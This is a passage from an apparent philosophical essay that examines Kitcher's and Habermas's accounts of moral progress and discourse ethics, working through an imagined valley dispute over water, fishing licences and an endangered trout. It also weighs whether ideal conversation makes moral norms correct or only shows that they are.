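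Kitcher also answers the "famous troublemakers" of moral philosophy, such as the one who says justice is whatever benefits the stronger. He invites those who object to a particular moral practice to join the conversation, and he asks those who reject ethics altogether what they would put in its place. The alternative he sees is the tense and limited social life of a chimpanzee troop. The orchard owner does have another alternative, which is ordinary morality for residents and less of it for outsiders. Kitcher thinks it would be very hard to find rules that separate the people who count from those who do not. That may be true of good rules, but prejudiced societies have lived by bad ones for a long time.

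Kitcher could say instead that he learned his conditions from history. According to Lane, he looks at the campaigns against slavery and for the rights of women and gay people, and expects the ideal conversation to emerge if one will "compress the history, collapse the stereotypes, focus only on the heroes". The conditions are then not arbitrary, but they depend on who picks the heroes, and a slave owner writing the same history would have picked different ones.

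Other theories of progress run into the same difficulty. Rahel Jaeggi, a German philosopher who contributed a comment to *Moral Progress*, wants to understand progress as a learning process. She does not want to start by listing which changes count as improvements, because such lists have often served colonial thinking. In *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, Fuerstein compares her with Dewey, whose account openly relies on liberal principles, and doubts that she can do without such principles. *Trust the Process* (2025) questions whether she needs to do without them, arguing that identifying particular social changes as progress is not inherently objectionable.

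If that is right, a philosopher can defend the assumption of equality as a moral claim, just as one can defend the claim that abolishing slavery was an improvement. The orchard owner will reject it, but no procedure was likely to convince him. It is better to start openly from a premise he rejects than to give him a veto over the workers' water. The philosopher then has to admit that at least one moral claim is already correct before the conversation begins.

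### Experts, the virtuous and the wounded

If the ideal conversation requires sympathy, it is unclear whether people who lack it may take part. Lalumera (2025) raises this problem for Kitcher in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, where she sees a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. She also questions the role of expertise.

The wounded are the people an existing norm harms. The term comes from the American pragmatist William James, who wrote that a moral philosopher who makes a bad mistake will soon hear of it from "the cries of the wounded". The wounded have the best claim to a place in the conversation because they know what the norm does to them, but suffering does not make people sympathetic to others. A seasonal worker who went thirsty while she watered the orchard owner's trees may hate him. If everyone had to show mutual engagement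 before joining the conversation, she would be shut out along with him.

It would be better to let everybody in and apply the conditions to what participants may treat as a good reason. Her report that the small ration made her ill is evidence regardless of how she feels about him, and so is his report about the trees. Their contempt for each other is not a good reason. This is easy in a hypothetical conversation, since one can imagine both of them as more generous than they are, but an actual assembly has to work with people as they are. It could turn away those who are openly contemptuous, but someone would have to judge who they were, and people in authority have often mistaken the anger of people who have been hurt for bad character.

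Expertise raises a similar problem. Kitcher requires proposals to fit the best available information, which gives a good deal of power to whoever decides what that is. A hydrologist can tell the valley how much water the orchards need, but if her model leaves out the shallow pools where young fish shelter, she may dismiss a true remark from a fishing family as a factual error. The families should therefore be able to question her before anyone uses her figures against them. Kitcher hopes that some philosophers will prove good at choosing topics and mediating discussions, but he gives them no authority to decide for everyone else, and hydrologists should have none either.

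### Appeals to God

Kitcher excludes claims that rest on religious authority, which removes a common support for prejudice. His rule would have excluded the religious arguments that defenders of slavery raised in John Woolman's day, but also Woolman's own religious arguments against it. Woolman's journal, as Kitcher describes it, is full of reflection on Christian duty, and Woolman tested his unease about slavery against texts he believed God had inspired.

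Kitcher thinks religion distorted that debate, and that Woolman made progress because he kept talking to people who saw things differently. But Woolman's opponents also had to take the scripture they shared with him seriously. Without it, he would have had only an unease that few of his neighbours felt. In Kitcher's defence, an ideal conversation would also have included the slaves, whose testimony would probably have helped Woolman's cause more than any text. Kitcher's rule therefore does the least damage where the people a norm harms can speak for themselves.

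The wording of the rule has changed too. In the 2021 principles that Kellogg lists, a proposal and the judgements supporting it must be "consistent with the best information available". A fishing family that believes God gave the river to its ancestors could claim to meet this condition, since no survey has disproved the belief. To exclude it, Kitcher needs his earlier and stronger claim that such beliefs are factual errors, which many people who argue carefully about water would reject. Habermas's approach is less demanding. It lets the family state its belief but not settle the matter with it, so people in the valley can discuss the river without first deciding whether God exists.

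### When nobody complains

Suppose that, by custom, only sons inherit the valley's fishing licences, and nobody minds. The daughters expect to work on shore and say they would not want a boat.

Kitcher calls this kind of situation false consciousness. In the definition Lane quotes, a community's moral practice treats certain ideals of the self, meaning ideas of what sort of person to become, as suitable for one group but not for another. Some members of the second group could in principle do well by pursuing those ideals, and at least some of them accept that the ideals are not for them. In the extreme case everyone accepts this and nobody complains. Philosophers use the related term "adaptive preference" for a want that people have adjusted to fit the few options open to them. For example, a daughter who would have loved to run a boat may grow up wanting only what people in the valley allow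 her to do.

Mutual engagement does not help here, because brothers who sincerely respond to what their sisters want will find that their sisters do not want a licence. Kitcher concedes that, under these conditions, sympathetic men "can understandably infer the permissibility of a patriarchal status quo".

He therefore adds two principles, which come last in Kellogg's list. Under the tenth, societies should periodically assess whether they can justify restricting some groups' ideals of the self, even if nobody has challenged the restriction. They should judge how urgent a review is by estimating how much suffering and confinement a custom would be causing if the usual assumptions behind it were wrong. The eleventh applies once somebody complains. If a few daughters asked for licences and their brothers replied that no decent girl wants to run a boat, the people of the valley would have to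 examine that idea of a decent girl before using it to withhold sympathy from the daughters.

Accepting a restriction is not always a sign of false consciousness. Kitcher expects social life always to confine people somewhat, and a rule against anyone opening the sluices at night frustrates the whole valley without insulting anyone. The licence custom is more suspect because it restricts only one group, and people are born into that group. Even so, some daughters may know all about fishing and prefer to stay on shore, and reviewers would be arrogant to assume otherwise.

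The valley could find out more by opening the licences to daughters and training those who asked. If thirty of them applied within five years, their earlier silence would look like poor evidence of contentment. If none applied, that would be only weak evidence that they were content, because their neighbours might still disapprove of women who fished.

### Does the valley owe anyone a review?

Lane agrees that people should think hard before dismissing a complaint, but he doubts they have any reason to reassess a custom no one complains about. He reads Kitcher as holding that a change is moral progress solely because the right procedure produced it. On that view, there is no separate moral truth that the licence custom might fail to match.

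Lane then considers two ways Kitcher could explain what is wrong with the custom. Kitcher could point out that it developed when men made all the decisions. But people can acquire a belief under pressure and keep it after free reflection, so a bad origin does not show that a fair conversation would reject the custom. Kitcher could also warn that a distorted outlook will lead later conversations astray. Lane replies that if properly conducted conversations determine what progress is, they cannot go astray. He concludes that Kitcher must either give up the duty to review or admit a moral standard outside the procedure. Lane would give up the duty, because he thinks people can hardly ever discover that a custom is wrong unless somebody tells them.

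The objection treats silence too much like acceptance. For Kitcher, a change is justified if an ideal conversation *would* endorse it. The daughters' silence reflects what they want now, given the knowledge and examples they have. They might reject the custom in a conversation where they learned that women elsewhere had run boats for generations. People in the valley would then be wrong about their custom by the procedure's own standard, although nobody had noticed. Kitcher's first principle also allows for this. He writes that a situation is problematic at first appearance *if* somebody resents it, but he doesn't write *only if*.

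Lane could still ask why the valley has to go looking for problems. An ideal conversation would probably endorse a norm of regular review. Its participants would know that many people in the past had put up with customs their descendants found intolerable, and none of them could be sure they weren't doing the same. The inquiry would be a small burden compared with a lifetime of needless confinement. Hospitals screen people who feel well for much the same reason. Lane thinks sympathetic, well-informed people probably wouldn't treat discomfort about a custom's origins as urgent. He is probably right, but a review would protect the daughters from present harm, whatever the custom's origins.

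His objection works better against the extreme case. If nobody in the valley has heard of a woman running a boat, or can imagine one, the best available information will not change the daughters' minds. Kitcher could get a different result only by giving the imagined daughters a wider sense of what is possible than any living person has. Someone would have to choose which possibilities to add, and that choice would raise the dilemma about strong conditions again. Such cases are probably rare, since most communities know of others that live differently.

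### Srinivasan's objection

Even when people do complain, others often ignore them. In "The Limits of Conversation", one of the comments in *Moral Progress*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that much moral progress has depended on power. Powerful people have long refused to hold the kind of conversation Kitcher describes, so the powerless have had to force change in other ways. She also thinks his picture could suggest that marginalised people need only speak up, when getting a hearing already takes a shift in power.

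Kellogg's account of women's suffrage in the United States fits her objection well. Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St. Louis in 1872, and when officials turned her away she took her case to the Supreme Court, where nine male justices ruled against her. Women did not win the vote nationally until 1920, though the suffragists' case had been just as good in 1872. Kellogg thinks it mattered that women had entered the workforce in large numbers towards the end of the First World War, which undercut the claim that they were too fragile.

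This is a convincing account of how change came about, and Kitcher largely accepts it. But he separates the question of what ethical progress is from that of how people come to make it. In his 2012 reply, he said that his theory has to answer only the first, as long as it does not make progress impossible or incomprehensible. Srinivasan's history mostly concerns the second. Men and women might have accepted equal suffrage in a fair conversation in 1872, even though nobody could have made the men hold one.

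A history of who took power from whom cannot replace the standard either. Like the suffragists, an armed gang of poor households that seized the sluices and sold the water back to everyone else would be taking power from the people who used to dominate them. Anyone who admires the suffragists but not the gang needs a reason beyond who won power.

Kitcher cannot entirely separate the two questions, though, because he uses history to find his method. In *A method for moral progress*, Kitcher (2022) asks how people abolished slavery, widened opportunities for women and grew more accepting of same-sex love. He hopes to learn from this how to make progress "less chancy and less bloody". If struggle produced most of the change in those cases, they are weak evidence that conversation is the right method. Lane grants that historians might find the great episodes of progress too different to share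 any single procedure. This problem affects Habermas less, since he starts from the rules of argument.

Power also affects how much anyone can learn from a real conversation. Suppose the fishing households, many of them in debt to the farmers, block the road to the orchards. If they keep it blocked until the farmers agree to a 10 per cent limit, that agreement will not show that the limit is right, because the farmers gave in to pressure. If the households block it only until the farmers agree to meet them, the discussion that follows could still be free, and perhaps freer than any the valley has had. The ideal of free conversation therefore allows protest as a way of getting a hearing, but not as a way of showing that the protesters' demands are right.

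### The third dry year

Prejudice, resignation and intimidation are defects that better conditions might remove, but some disagreements could outlast them. Suppose a third straight drought leaves the valley with enough water to keep either the orchards alive or the river flowing. Dividing the water would save neither. The river contains a species of trout that lives nowhere else. One group thinks that 40 families should not lose their livelihoods for the sake of a fish. The other thinks that nobody may wipe out a species to protect an income. Each group includes both farmers and fishing families, and the two groups fully understand each other's reasons.

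In an ordinary drought, it would help to seek a limit that everyone can tolerate rather than a full consensus. The farmers might be able to live with any limit between 12 and 20 per cent extra water, and the fishing households with anything up to 15. Both groups could then tolerate a limit between 12 and 15, even if the farmers would prefer 20 and the fishing households would prefer that the farms took nothing extra. Habermas wants participants to accept a norm for the same reasons, so he might find no agreement here. Any limit in that range would count as agreement under Kitcher's weaker requirement, so a skilful chairman could steer the valley towards the one he liked. Kitcher's requirement also gives resigned people less protection, since they can tolerate a great deal.

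In the third dry year, no plan is tolerable to both sides, because people who think it wrong to destroy the trout cannot tolerate a plan that destroys them, and the farm families cannot tolerate ruin. Kitcher would first have both sides explain how they weigh the losses and discuss whether each scheme responds to everyone's predicament. That might change some minds, but not necessarily all.

Part of the quarrel is factual. The farmers' supporters think the trout would survive in spring-fed pools upstream, their opponents doubt it, and nobody knows who is right. Each side can grant that the other would be judging as an ideal participant should if it were right about the pools. Kitcher calls this conditional mutual engagement, and he uses it to identify disagreements that groups should tolerate. If two valleys with separate rivers disagreed in this way, each could follow its own view and leave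 the other alone. But these two sides share one river, so they still have to decide who gets the water, even if they respect each other.

Kitcher also allows willing groups to try out a disputed answer, though others should assess the experiment first, because not all experiments are permissible. In a milder year, the valley could reasonably let one small tributary run dry, with the consent of everyone living on it, to see whether trout came back from the pools. Drying out the whole river would be unreasonable, because the experiment could not be reversed if the trout died. A trial also could not settle how much the trout matter. If it showed that they would die out, some people would still put the 40 families first, without making a factual mistake.

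Habermas would turn to compromise when participants have no common interest. In *Between Facts and Norms*, he says the parties may accept a compromise for different reasons, provided that it leaves everyone better off than having no arrangement, and that nobody benefits without contributing or contributes more than they gain. The two sides in the valley might draw lots for the water, with the winners compensating the losers. But someone who thinks it wrong to destroy a species will not let a lottery decide whether it survives, just as most people would not let one decide whether to allow slavery. Compromise suits conflicts of interest, and the two sides disagree about whether this is one. The farmers' supporters may see two competing interests, while the trout's defenders see a moral limit on what anyone may bargain away.

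The test may therefore give no answer. Kitcher accepts this possibility, and Lane quotes him as writing that "the core of ethical truth is surrounded by a periphery of pluralism". He compares ethics to transport, where people want journeys to be both fast and safe but sometimes have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Ethics also has several functions, and where they conflict, two traditions might both go on improving for ever without converging. He thinks that in such a case neither the disputed claim nor its denial is true.

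Kitcher warns against assuming that this happens often, because people have so rarely come close to the conditions of ideal deliberation. For the same reason, it is hard to be confident that it happens rarely. A moral realist could add that the question about the third dry year has a right answer, which the parties have failed to find. Many people on both sides in the valley would probably agree, since they think their opponents are mistaken, not merely loyal to a different tradition.

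The farms are upstream and control the sluices, so if the valley council waits for a consensus, the farms will keep the water for their orchards and the trout will die. The council would therefore have to decide without one, perhaps by a vote after hearing both sides. Its decision could be legitimate, and the losers might have a duty to obey it, but they would not have to concede that it was right.

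## Does the conversation make a norm correct, or only show that it is?

In the valley's quarrel during the third dry year, a moral realist would say that one side has missed a fact about how much the trout matter. Someone who thinks ideal conversations make norms correct would say either that one side has misjudged what everyone could accept, or that neither side is mistaken because neither plan is one that everyone could accept.

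### Cakes, trials and lotteries

John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedure for reaching a just result, and philosophers who disagree about Habermas and Kitcher have borrowed the distinction. López de Lizaga (2008), in *Ética del discurso y realismo moral*, goes through Rawls's examples. People who want equal slices of a cake can have one of them cut it and take the last slice. She will cut evenly to avoid getting the smallest piece. This procedure is *perfect*, because everyone knows beforehand what a fair result is and the procedure guarantees it. A criminal trial is *imperfect*, because it ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but even a well-run trial sometimes fails. A lottery is *pure*, because nobody deserves to win beforehand, and whoever holds the winning ticket is the rightful winner if the draw was honest.

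A conversation about the dry-year rule is like a trial if the rule is right or wrong whatever anyone concludes. It is more like a lottery if the rule is right because everyone would accept it under good conditions, since the only way to criticise the result is then to criticise the procedure. But the lottery comparison is limited, because people in a conversation accept a rule because something persuades them, while nobody gives reasons for a winning number.

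Three positions follow. In the formulas below, N is a norm, C is an ideal conversation and A is an actual one.

| Position | Formula | If the whole valley agreed on a rule that seems terrible |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | C's endorsing N raises the probability that N is correct. | The rule may be wrong however well they talked. |
| Ideal constitutive | N is correct if and only if C would endorse N, and it is correct because C would endorse it. | If the rule is wrong, their conversation fell short of C. |
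| Actual constitutive | N is correct if and only if A did endorse N, and it is correct because A endorsed it. | The rule is correct. |

The "because" clauses are necessary. A realist could believe that ideal conversations never lead to mistakes and accept "N is correct if and only if C would endorse N". She would deny only that the endorsement makes N correct. Similarly, a thermometer that never failed would show a fever if and only if the child had one, but the reading would not cause the fever.

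The actual constitutive formula suits contracts and club rules, but it is hard to defend as an account of morality. Two societies that agreed on opposite norms would both be right, and neither could later find out that it had been wrong. Restricting the formula to conversations that meet all the ideal conditions would probably leave no correct norms, since no actual conversation has met them.

### Which position does Habermas hold?

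Habermas once explained truth and moral rightness in much the same way, by what people would agree on after ideal argument. He later abandoned this account of truth. The people in the valley, for example, might have excellent grounds for believing that 20 per cent more water will save the crops, but the crops might die anyway. He kept the account for moral norms, where he thinks there is no independent object for people to get wrong. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rightness for Habermas as "ideal warranted assertibility", which means that a norm is right if people arguing under ideal conditions would be entitled to assert that it deserves everyone's acceptance. He stated this ideal constitutive position clearly in *Truth and Justification* (1999), where he wrote that agreement under such conditions guarantees that a moral judgement is correct.

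Habermas is less clear in *Communicative Ethics*, where he describes moral insight as a mixture of construction and discovery. People produce norms by arguing, but they cannot choose the structure of argument, which imposes the moral point of view on them. His followers still disagree about whether consensus defines rightness or only tests for it.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2002), in *Realismo y constructivismo en la Teoría moral kantiana*, thinks Habermas has to choose between two readings of his remark that only norms expressing a common interest of everyone affected can win justified agreement. On the first reading, ideal participants agree only on norms that already serve a common interest. On the second, whatever they agree on counts as the common interest because they agreed on it. Lafont argues that the second reading turns morality into a matter of decision. She cites the German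 philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, who objected to discourse ethics that a final agreement is an act of collective will, so the real issue is who gets to take part in deciding. Since Habermas has always insisted that moral argument gives people knowledge, Lafont concludes that he should accept the first reading. On her own account, a norm is correct if and only if it is equally in everyone's interest. Discussion is the best way to find out whether it is, but it can fail, just as a trial can.

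Lafont's case is strongest when people learn something new. Suppose the valley adopts a 14 per cent limit after the best possible discussion, and ten years later the town's wells turn salty, which no hydrologist could have predicted. Most people would say that the rule had been wrong from the start, though nobody was to blame. Habermas ties a norm's validity to the information available when people tested it, so he seems forced to say that the rule was valid and later became invalid. Lafont replies that people do not talk about justice that way, and that only their justification for thinking a norm just changes over time.

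López de Lizaga defends Habermas by arguing that when an agreement everyone has accepted still looks unjust, critics can always point to something wrong with the conditions under which it was reached. Spaniards who opposed the Enlightenment, for example, once cheered King Ferdinand VII with "Long live our chains!" A critic can object to their consent without a list of true human interests, by pointing out that they had too little education and freedom to form their own opinions. For López de Lizaga, a real discussion is a pure procedure that people carry out under imperfect conditions, so its results are always open to revision.

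This works for the cheering Spaniards but less well for the salty wells. López de Lizaga says that unforeseen effects create a new situation, which people must discuss afresh, and that realists cannot foresee such effects any better. He is right about that, but the dispute is about what to say once the effects are known. A defender of the constitutive view would do better to assume that the ideal participants have full information, not just what was foreseeable. They would then have known about the salt and rejected the rule, so the rule was wrong from the beginning. But then living people may often be unable to tell what C would endorse.

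### Kitcher and Estlund

Kitcher's version replaces a single ideal conversation with an endless series. In passages collected in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, he writes that progress "happens when justification sticks", and he calls moral judgements "true" only if they would prove stable in the long run under the right method. Park (2024), in *Authority, Objectivity, and Progress in Naturalistic Ethics*, describes this as putting progress before truth. On this view, people make progress by solving problems rather than by getting closer to moral truths, and the solutions that last are called truths.

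This is an ideal constitutive view, but the C in Kitcher's formula keeps changing. Habermas takes the conditions of discourse from the presuppositions of argument, whereas Kitcher expects people to keep improving their idea of the ideal conversation without ever reaching a final version. Suppose people conversing under today's conditions would endorse the 14 per cent limit, and people conversing under next century's would reject it. Kitcher has to explain why next century's conditions are better. He cannot say that they lead to more correct norms, since the conversation is supposed to determine which norms are correct. He could say that people conversing under today's conditions would approve the new ones, but then people who started with bad conditions might approve bad changes.

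In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American political philosopher David Estlund asks why anyone should obey a democratic law they think is wrong. If only fairness mattered, the valley's council could toss a coin between the orchards and the trout, since a coin gives both sides an equal chance. Most people would think that absurd. Estlund thinks this is because discussion and voting have some tendency to reach right decisions, by a standard that does not depend on the vote. He also thinks a wrong law can bind people, much as a jury's mistaken verdict still has authority, partly because trials tend to do better than guessing. The trout's defenders could therefore owe the council obedience even if they are right about the trout. Estlund treats a good procedure as evidence that a decision is correct, but as part of what makes it legitimate.

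### Do the reasons do all the work?

In a good conversation, people would accept the equal-ration rule because the seasonal workers would otherwise go thirsty. But if they accept the rule for that reason, perhaps the same reason makes it right, and their agreement adds nothing. Philosophers call this the redundancy objection, and critics of Scanlon also raise it against his appeal to reasonable rejection.

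Lafont's version of the objection, aimed at Habermas, is that the conversation is either superfluous or does not guarantee correctness. To guarantee that the participants never endorse a wrong norm, a theorist must assume that they know all the norm's consequences and every interest it affects, and that no bad argument ever persuades them. Such people would already be right, so they would not need to convince one another. Participants more like human beings would need one another's arguments, but they could all agree and still be wrong.

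A defender of the constitutive view can reply that having a reason differs from having enough reason. The workers' thirst, the dying trees and the smaller catch are all reasons before anyone speaks, but none of them determines how the farms and the fishing households should divide a shortage. On this view, a division is right if all of them could accept it in light of those reasons, and there is no further fact about the right division to discover. Ideal participants who knew everything about the trees and the fish would therefore still have to agree on a division.

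The reply is convincing for some norms and not for others. Leaving workers thirsty seems wrong because of the thirst itself, rather than because an ideal conversation would reject it. It is easier to believe that a 14 per cent limit with a fund for lean seasons is fair because everyone could accept it. But Habermas would leave the exact figure to bargaining, so the cases that best fit the constitutive view are close to the edge of what he counts as morality.

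### Waiting for everyone else

Habermas says that people must test a norm together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahon (2000), in *Discourse and morality*, distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of this claim. On the weak reading, each participant works out alone which rule would serve everyone's interests, and all reach the same answer. On the strong reading, which McMahon attributes to Habermas, the group makes the judgement, and each participant must suspend her own until all the others have given theirs.

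McMahon thinks the strong idea is incoherent. If a boat owner cannot say whether the rule is valid until the other 239 households have spoken, and they are all waiting too, nobody has a reason to judge anything. He also objects that the rule would stop being valid as soon as someone broke it. An orchard owner who opened his sluice at night would no longer be part of the joint judgement, so his neighbours could not say he had done wrong.

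The first problem is less serious than it looks. Two people cannot be married unless both consent, but each can have reasons to consent before the other has answered. Likewise, the boat owner could ask whether she has good reason to refuse the rule, given what she has heard so far. She can change her answer when a neighbour raises something she had missed. Since Habermas wants everyone to accept the rule for the same reasons, she also has to consider which reasons would persuade the others. In practice, people do this by making proposals, hearing objections and trying again.

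The objection about rule-breaking is a serious problem for the actual constitutive formula, which makes a norm's validity depend on the agreement people really give, but a much smaller one for the ideal formula. Opening his sluice does not change what the orchard owner would accept in an ideal conversation, so his neighbours can still say that he broke a valid rule.

### Rules for people who are not ideal

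Suppose someone proposes a meter on every pump because the farmers do not trust one another. The participants in C are honest, well informed and responsive to one another's needs, so they would have no use for meters and might well refuse to pay for them. That does not show that the real valley, where people cheat, should do without them.

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope called this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by defining how things are in terms of what would happen under certain conditions, while overlooking that those conditions would change the thing being defined. The ideal constitutive formula may well commit this fallacy, because it tests norms for suspicious, ill-informed people by what trusting, well-informed people would accept.

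Peter Railton and Michael Smith, who worked on similar "would" theories about what is good for a person or what a person has reason to do, found a way around the problem. Smith uses the example of a squash player who has just lost heavily and badly wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were calm, he would walk over and shake hands. But in his current state he had better stay away, and his calm self would advise him to. Similarly, a norm is correct for the valley if C would endorse it *for the valley as it is*, and ideal participants who knew about the cheating would recommend the meters. This also means revising Habermas's test, which is based on what happens if people generally observe a norm. An unmetered limit might work well if every farm kept to it, but ruin the honest farms if a quarter did not.

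That solves the problem with the meters, but it leaves unclear whose wants the participants should consider. In Kitcher's conversation, a farmer might become content with 14 per cent because he has come to care about the fishing families, but the actual farmer has not. If the participants go by what actual people want, they have to consider the orchard owner's wish that the workers make do with less. If they go by what people would want after mutual engagement, they will choose a rule that suits people more generous than those who live in the valley. They could instead consider actual people's needs and ignore any wish that depends on contempt. That seems right to most decent people, though it adds more moral assumptions to the conditions of the conversation.

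### Why should the outcome matter?

Lane raises a problem for the view that moral progress consists only in following the right procedure. Abolishing slavery mattered enormously, unlike putting one's books in alphabetical order. A realist can explain the difference by pointing to the wrong that abolition ended. A pure proceduralist can appeal only to the procedure, and so has to explain why its results matter when the results of a lottery, in themselves, do not.

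Kitcher thinks people invented ethics because they needed to stop ignoring one another's wants. Each solution has created new problems, so the need has lasted. In his view, the ideal conversation and its results matter because that need matters.

Lane finds this ambiguous. If early humans only wanted to escape the unpleasantness of living with quarrels, the need was self-interested. But people who condemn slavery do not mean that it makes group life unpleasant, so on this interpretation Kitcher has explained their moral beliefs by turning them into beliefs about something else. If the need was to become more responsive to others *for its own sake*, the results matter morally, but responsiveness is then a moral goal outside the procedure, and the procedure is no longer pure. Lane points out that Kitcher once accused the biologist E. O. Wilson of wavering similarly between denying that ethics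 has any objective basis and quietly giving some desires special authority.

Kitcher could say that asking what serves people's lives together is better than asking what matters in itself. Scientists sometimes make progress by replacing a bad question, so perhaps moral philosophers can too. Lane replies that this assumes the point at issue, because the new question is better only if the purpose of moral inquiry is to satisfy people's preferences.

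Park is more sympathetic to Kitcher. He thinks morality gets its authority from its function of solving the problems of living together, and that a justification of morality does not have to convince every conceivable agent, only to give reasons to creatures like human beings, who already feel sympathy, guilt and resentment. This is a good answer to someone who asks why people should bother with morality, but it gives less support to the claim that the conversation alone makes a norm correct. A fire brigade is also important because of its function, and that is because fires are bad whether or not there is a brigade. If morality is important in the same way, the problems it solves are bad independently of the conversation.

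Lane suggests that the proceduralist could avoid the problem by treating morality as a joint project that creates its own facts. Money and marriages exist because people take part in practices that create them, and moral facts might exist in a similar way. The comparison is attractive, but money depends on what people *actually* accept. If moral facts did too, a society that wholeheartedly took part in slavery would make slavery right, which is the main problem with the actual constitutive formula.

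It would be better to admit that the importance of acceptance comes from outside the conversation. Benhabib's premise that people owe one another respect would explain why it matters whether the fishing families could accept a rule. The conversation could still determine which rules are right, but it would not be the source of all moral correctness, because the duty of respect would not depend on it.

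### What would the conversation detect?

The evidential view can easily explain why right answers matter. Its defenders need to say what the independent facts are and why the outcome of a conversation would match them.

Lafont proposes interests that no human being could rationally give up. She stresses that these are not mysterious, since her opponents also believe that people have interests and deny only that everyone shares any of this kind. The interest in drinking water is a good candidate, and it explains the equal-ration rule well. The third dry year is harder to explain, because it is doubtful that all human beings share such an interest in the survival of one species of trout, and the farm families' interest in their livelihoods conflicts with whatever interest others have in the river. Lafont accepts that whether any such shared interests exist is an open empirical question. If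 none did, she thinks, it would make no sense to call a norm just or unjust.

López de Lizaga asks how people could know about these interests except through discussion. He thinks the comparison with a trial is misleading, because jurors are finding out what happened, and everyone agrees beforehand that the guilty should be convicted and the innocent acquitted. People in the valley disagree about what a right result would be. He adds that they meet to reconcile conflicting interests rather than to discover a common one. That description fits a dispute about percentages well, but it fits the trout's defenders poorly, because they think they see something their opponents have missed.

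He concedes that one of Lafont's arguments raises a serious problem for Habermas. If there are no common interests to discover, it is unclear how agreeing that a rule is right differs from striking a fair bargain. Habermas can answer that people who agree on a norm, unlike bargainers, agree for the same reasons. But the most natural shared reason is that the norm is equally good for everyone, which is the fact Lafont takes to be independent of the conversation. Habermas replies that people know what equal consideration requires only at the end of the discussion. Lafont could accept that too, since people often learn only at the end of an inquiry what was true from the beginning.

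A conversation would track facts about interests because people tend to know more than strangers do about what hurts them. Suppose the valley's residents think the dry-year rule is as likely to be right as wrong, and suppose people in a good conversation would endorse nine in ten right rules but only three in ten wrong ones. If they endorse the dry-year rule, the probability that it is right rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A meeting of the farm households alone might approve nine in ten rules that favour farms, whether right or wrong, in which case its approval would leave the probability at 50 per cent.

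These figures are invented, and it would be hard to replace them with real ones. A manufacturer can check a thermometer against another known to be accurate. To check a conversation, we would need norms we already know to be correct. The abolition of slavery and Kitcher's other historical cases could serve. But these cases are few, and none of the debates came close to the ideal conditions, so they are weak evidence of how reliable an ideal conversation would be.

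Talking also makes people's judgments less independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. If five people who are each right 60 per cent of the time reach the same verdict independently, and the chances were even to begin with, the verdict is 88 per cent likely to be right. If four of them simply follow the first, it is only 60 per cent likely. But a conversation also gives each person information that may make her a better judge. The gain probably outweighs the loss when the farmers are learning what the fishing families would lose, but nobody has shown that talking makes people better at judging how much a species of trout matters.

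The evidential view, that ideal conversation only shows which norms are correct, is most convincing for basic needs, where the reasons for a norm seem to make it correct even without the conversation. It is less convincing about how people with comparable claims should share a burden, because it is hard to say what the correct division would be apart from what all of them could accept. It is therefore tempting to hold a mixed view, that conversation reveals some moral facts and helps to settle others.

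### Ideal endorsement does not require a meeting

On the ideal constitutive view, a norm is correct because everyone affected *would* endorse it in an ideal conversation. If they would all endorse the dry-year rule, then it is correct before the households meet and even if they never do. Similarly, a lump of sugar is soluble because it would dissolve in water, even if nobody ever puts it in any.

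"Everyone's acceptance makes the norm correct" does not imply "everyone has to take part", though the two are easy to confuse. "Acceptance" could mean the acceptance people would give or the acceptance they have given, and taking part is part of what makes the norm correct only in the second case. Someone who wants actual participation to have that role must either adopt the actual constitutive formula, with all its difficulties, or find another argument.

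According to the older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas holds that a person's moral judgement is fully reasonable only if it comes out of actual discourse with everyone affected. This is a condition on *judging* that a norm is correct. By his standard, the water engineer who works out the right rule alone is not fully justified in believing it, but the rule is still correct.

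There may be an exception where an ideal conversation could end in more than one way, such as with a 14 per cent limit and a fund for lean seasons, or with a 12 per cent limit and no fund. Ideal endorsement would not settle which to adopt. Once the valley had actually chosen the 12 per cent limit, a farm that took 14 per cent would be doing something wrong, partly because of that choice, though the valley could also have made the choice by tossing a coin.

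## What does hearing people add to imagining what they would say?

If the dry-year rule is correct because everyone *would* accept it in an ideal conversation, it is correct whether or not anyone holds that conversation. People in the valley still have to find out whether everyone would accept it. Suppose the council's clerk, who is fair-minded and has lived there for thirty years, offers to work this out alone. She will spend the winter imagining the conversation, giving each of the 240 households and the seasonal workers their turn, and in spring she will report what they would all have accepted.

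Habermas and Kitcher both have reasons to object to her plan, but both have also written things that seem to allow it.

### What the texts require

Habermas's complaint that Kant leaves each person to test norms in her own head also applies to the American philosopher G. H. Mead. Mead asked the person judging to put herself in the position of everyone affected, which he called ideal role-taking. Habermas wants everyone to do this together and in public, so that a fishing family could hear how the farmers picture its life and correct them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also accuses Rawls of designing society's basic norms "on the drafting table" and then checking society against the design. Habermas leaves designing the norms to citizens, whose agreement depends on a yes or no from each individual, which he calls "nonsubstitutable".

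But Habermas also permits advocatory discourse, in which participants speak for absent people by imagining their point of view. In *Communicative Ethics*, he says that his test places a greater burden of justification on "the isolated judging subject" than Kant's does. He would have no reason to say this if nobody were allowed to judge alone. The clerk may therefore form an opinion about the rule, provided she meets a higher standard than Kant's test of what she could will for everyone.

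In *Naturalising Kant*, Kitcher (2022) asks whether it matters who makes the laws. It obviously does in actual states, but Kant's ideal lawmakers are interchangeable because they all reason alike. Kitcher thinks Rawls kept this feature, since one person behind the veil of ignorance can deliberate for everybody. He thinks Scanlon kept much of it too, because a timeless standard of reason overrides any differences among Scanlon's lawmakers. Kitcher argues that if the differences between people matter morally, no single member of the community "can stand for all".

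Yet the same article says that individuals make moral progress when they "simulate deliberations" according to Kitcher's norms. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* quotes a footnote in which Kitcher grants that people cannot assemble a group for every moral problem, and says that someone deliberating alone should try to "follow the contours of the conversation the pertinent group would have". The clerk could say that she proposes to do this.

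### Does the difference disappear?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against Habermas that no actual discussion can include everyone a norm affects, so he has to accept discussions in which a few people imagine what the rest would say. In the extreme case, two farmers could speak for their whole valley and its descendants. The entry concludes that the difference between this and one person thinking alone "has all but disappeared", and that Habermas can no longer claim that real dialogue is a better way to find out which norms are valid.

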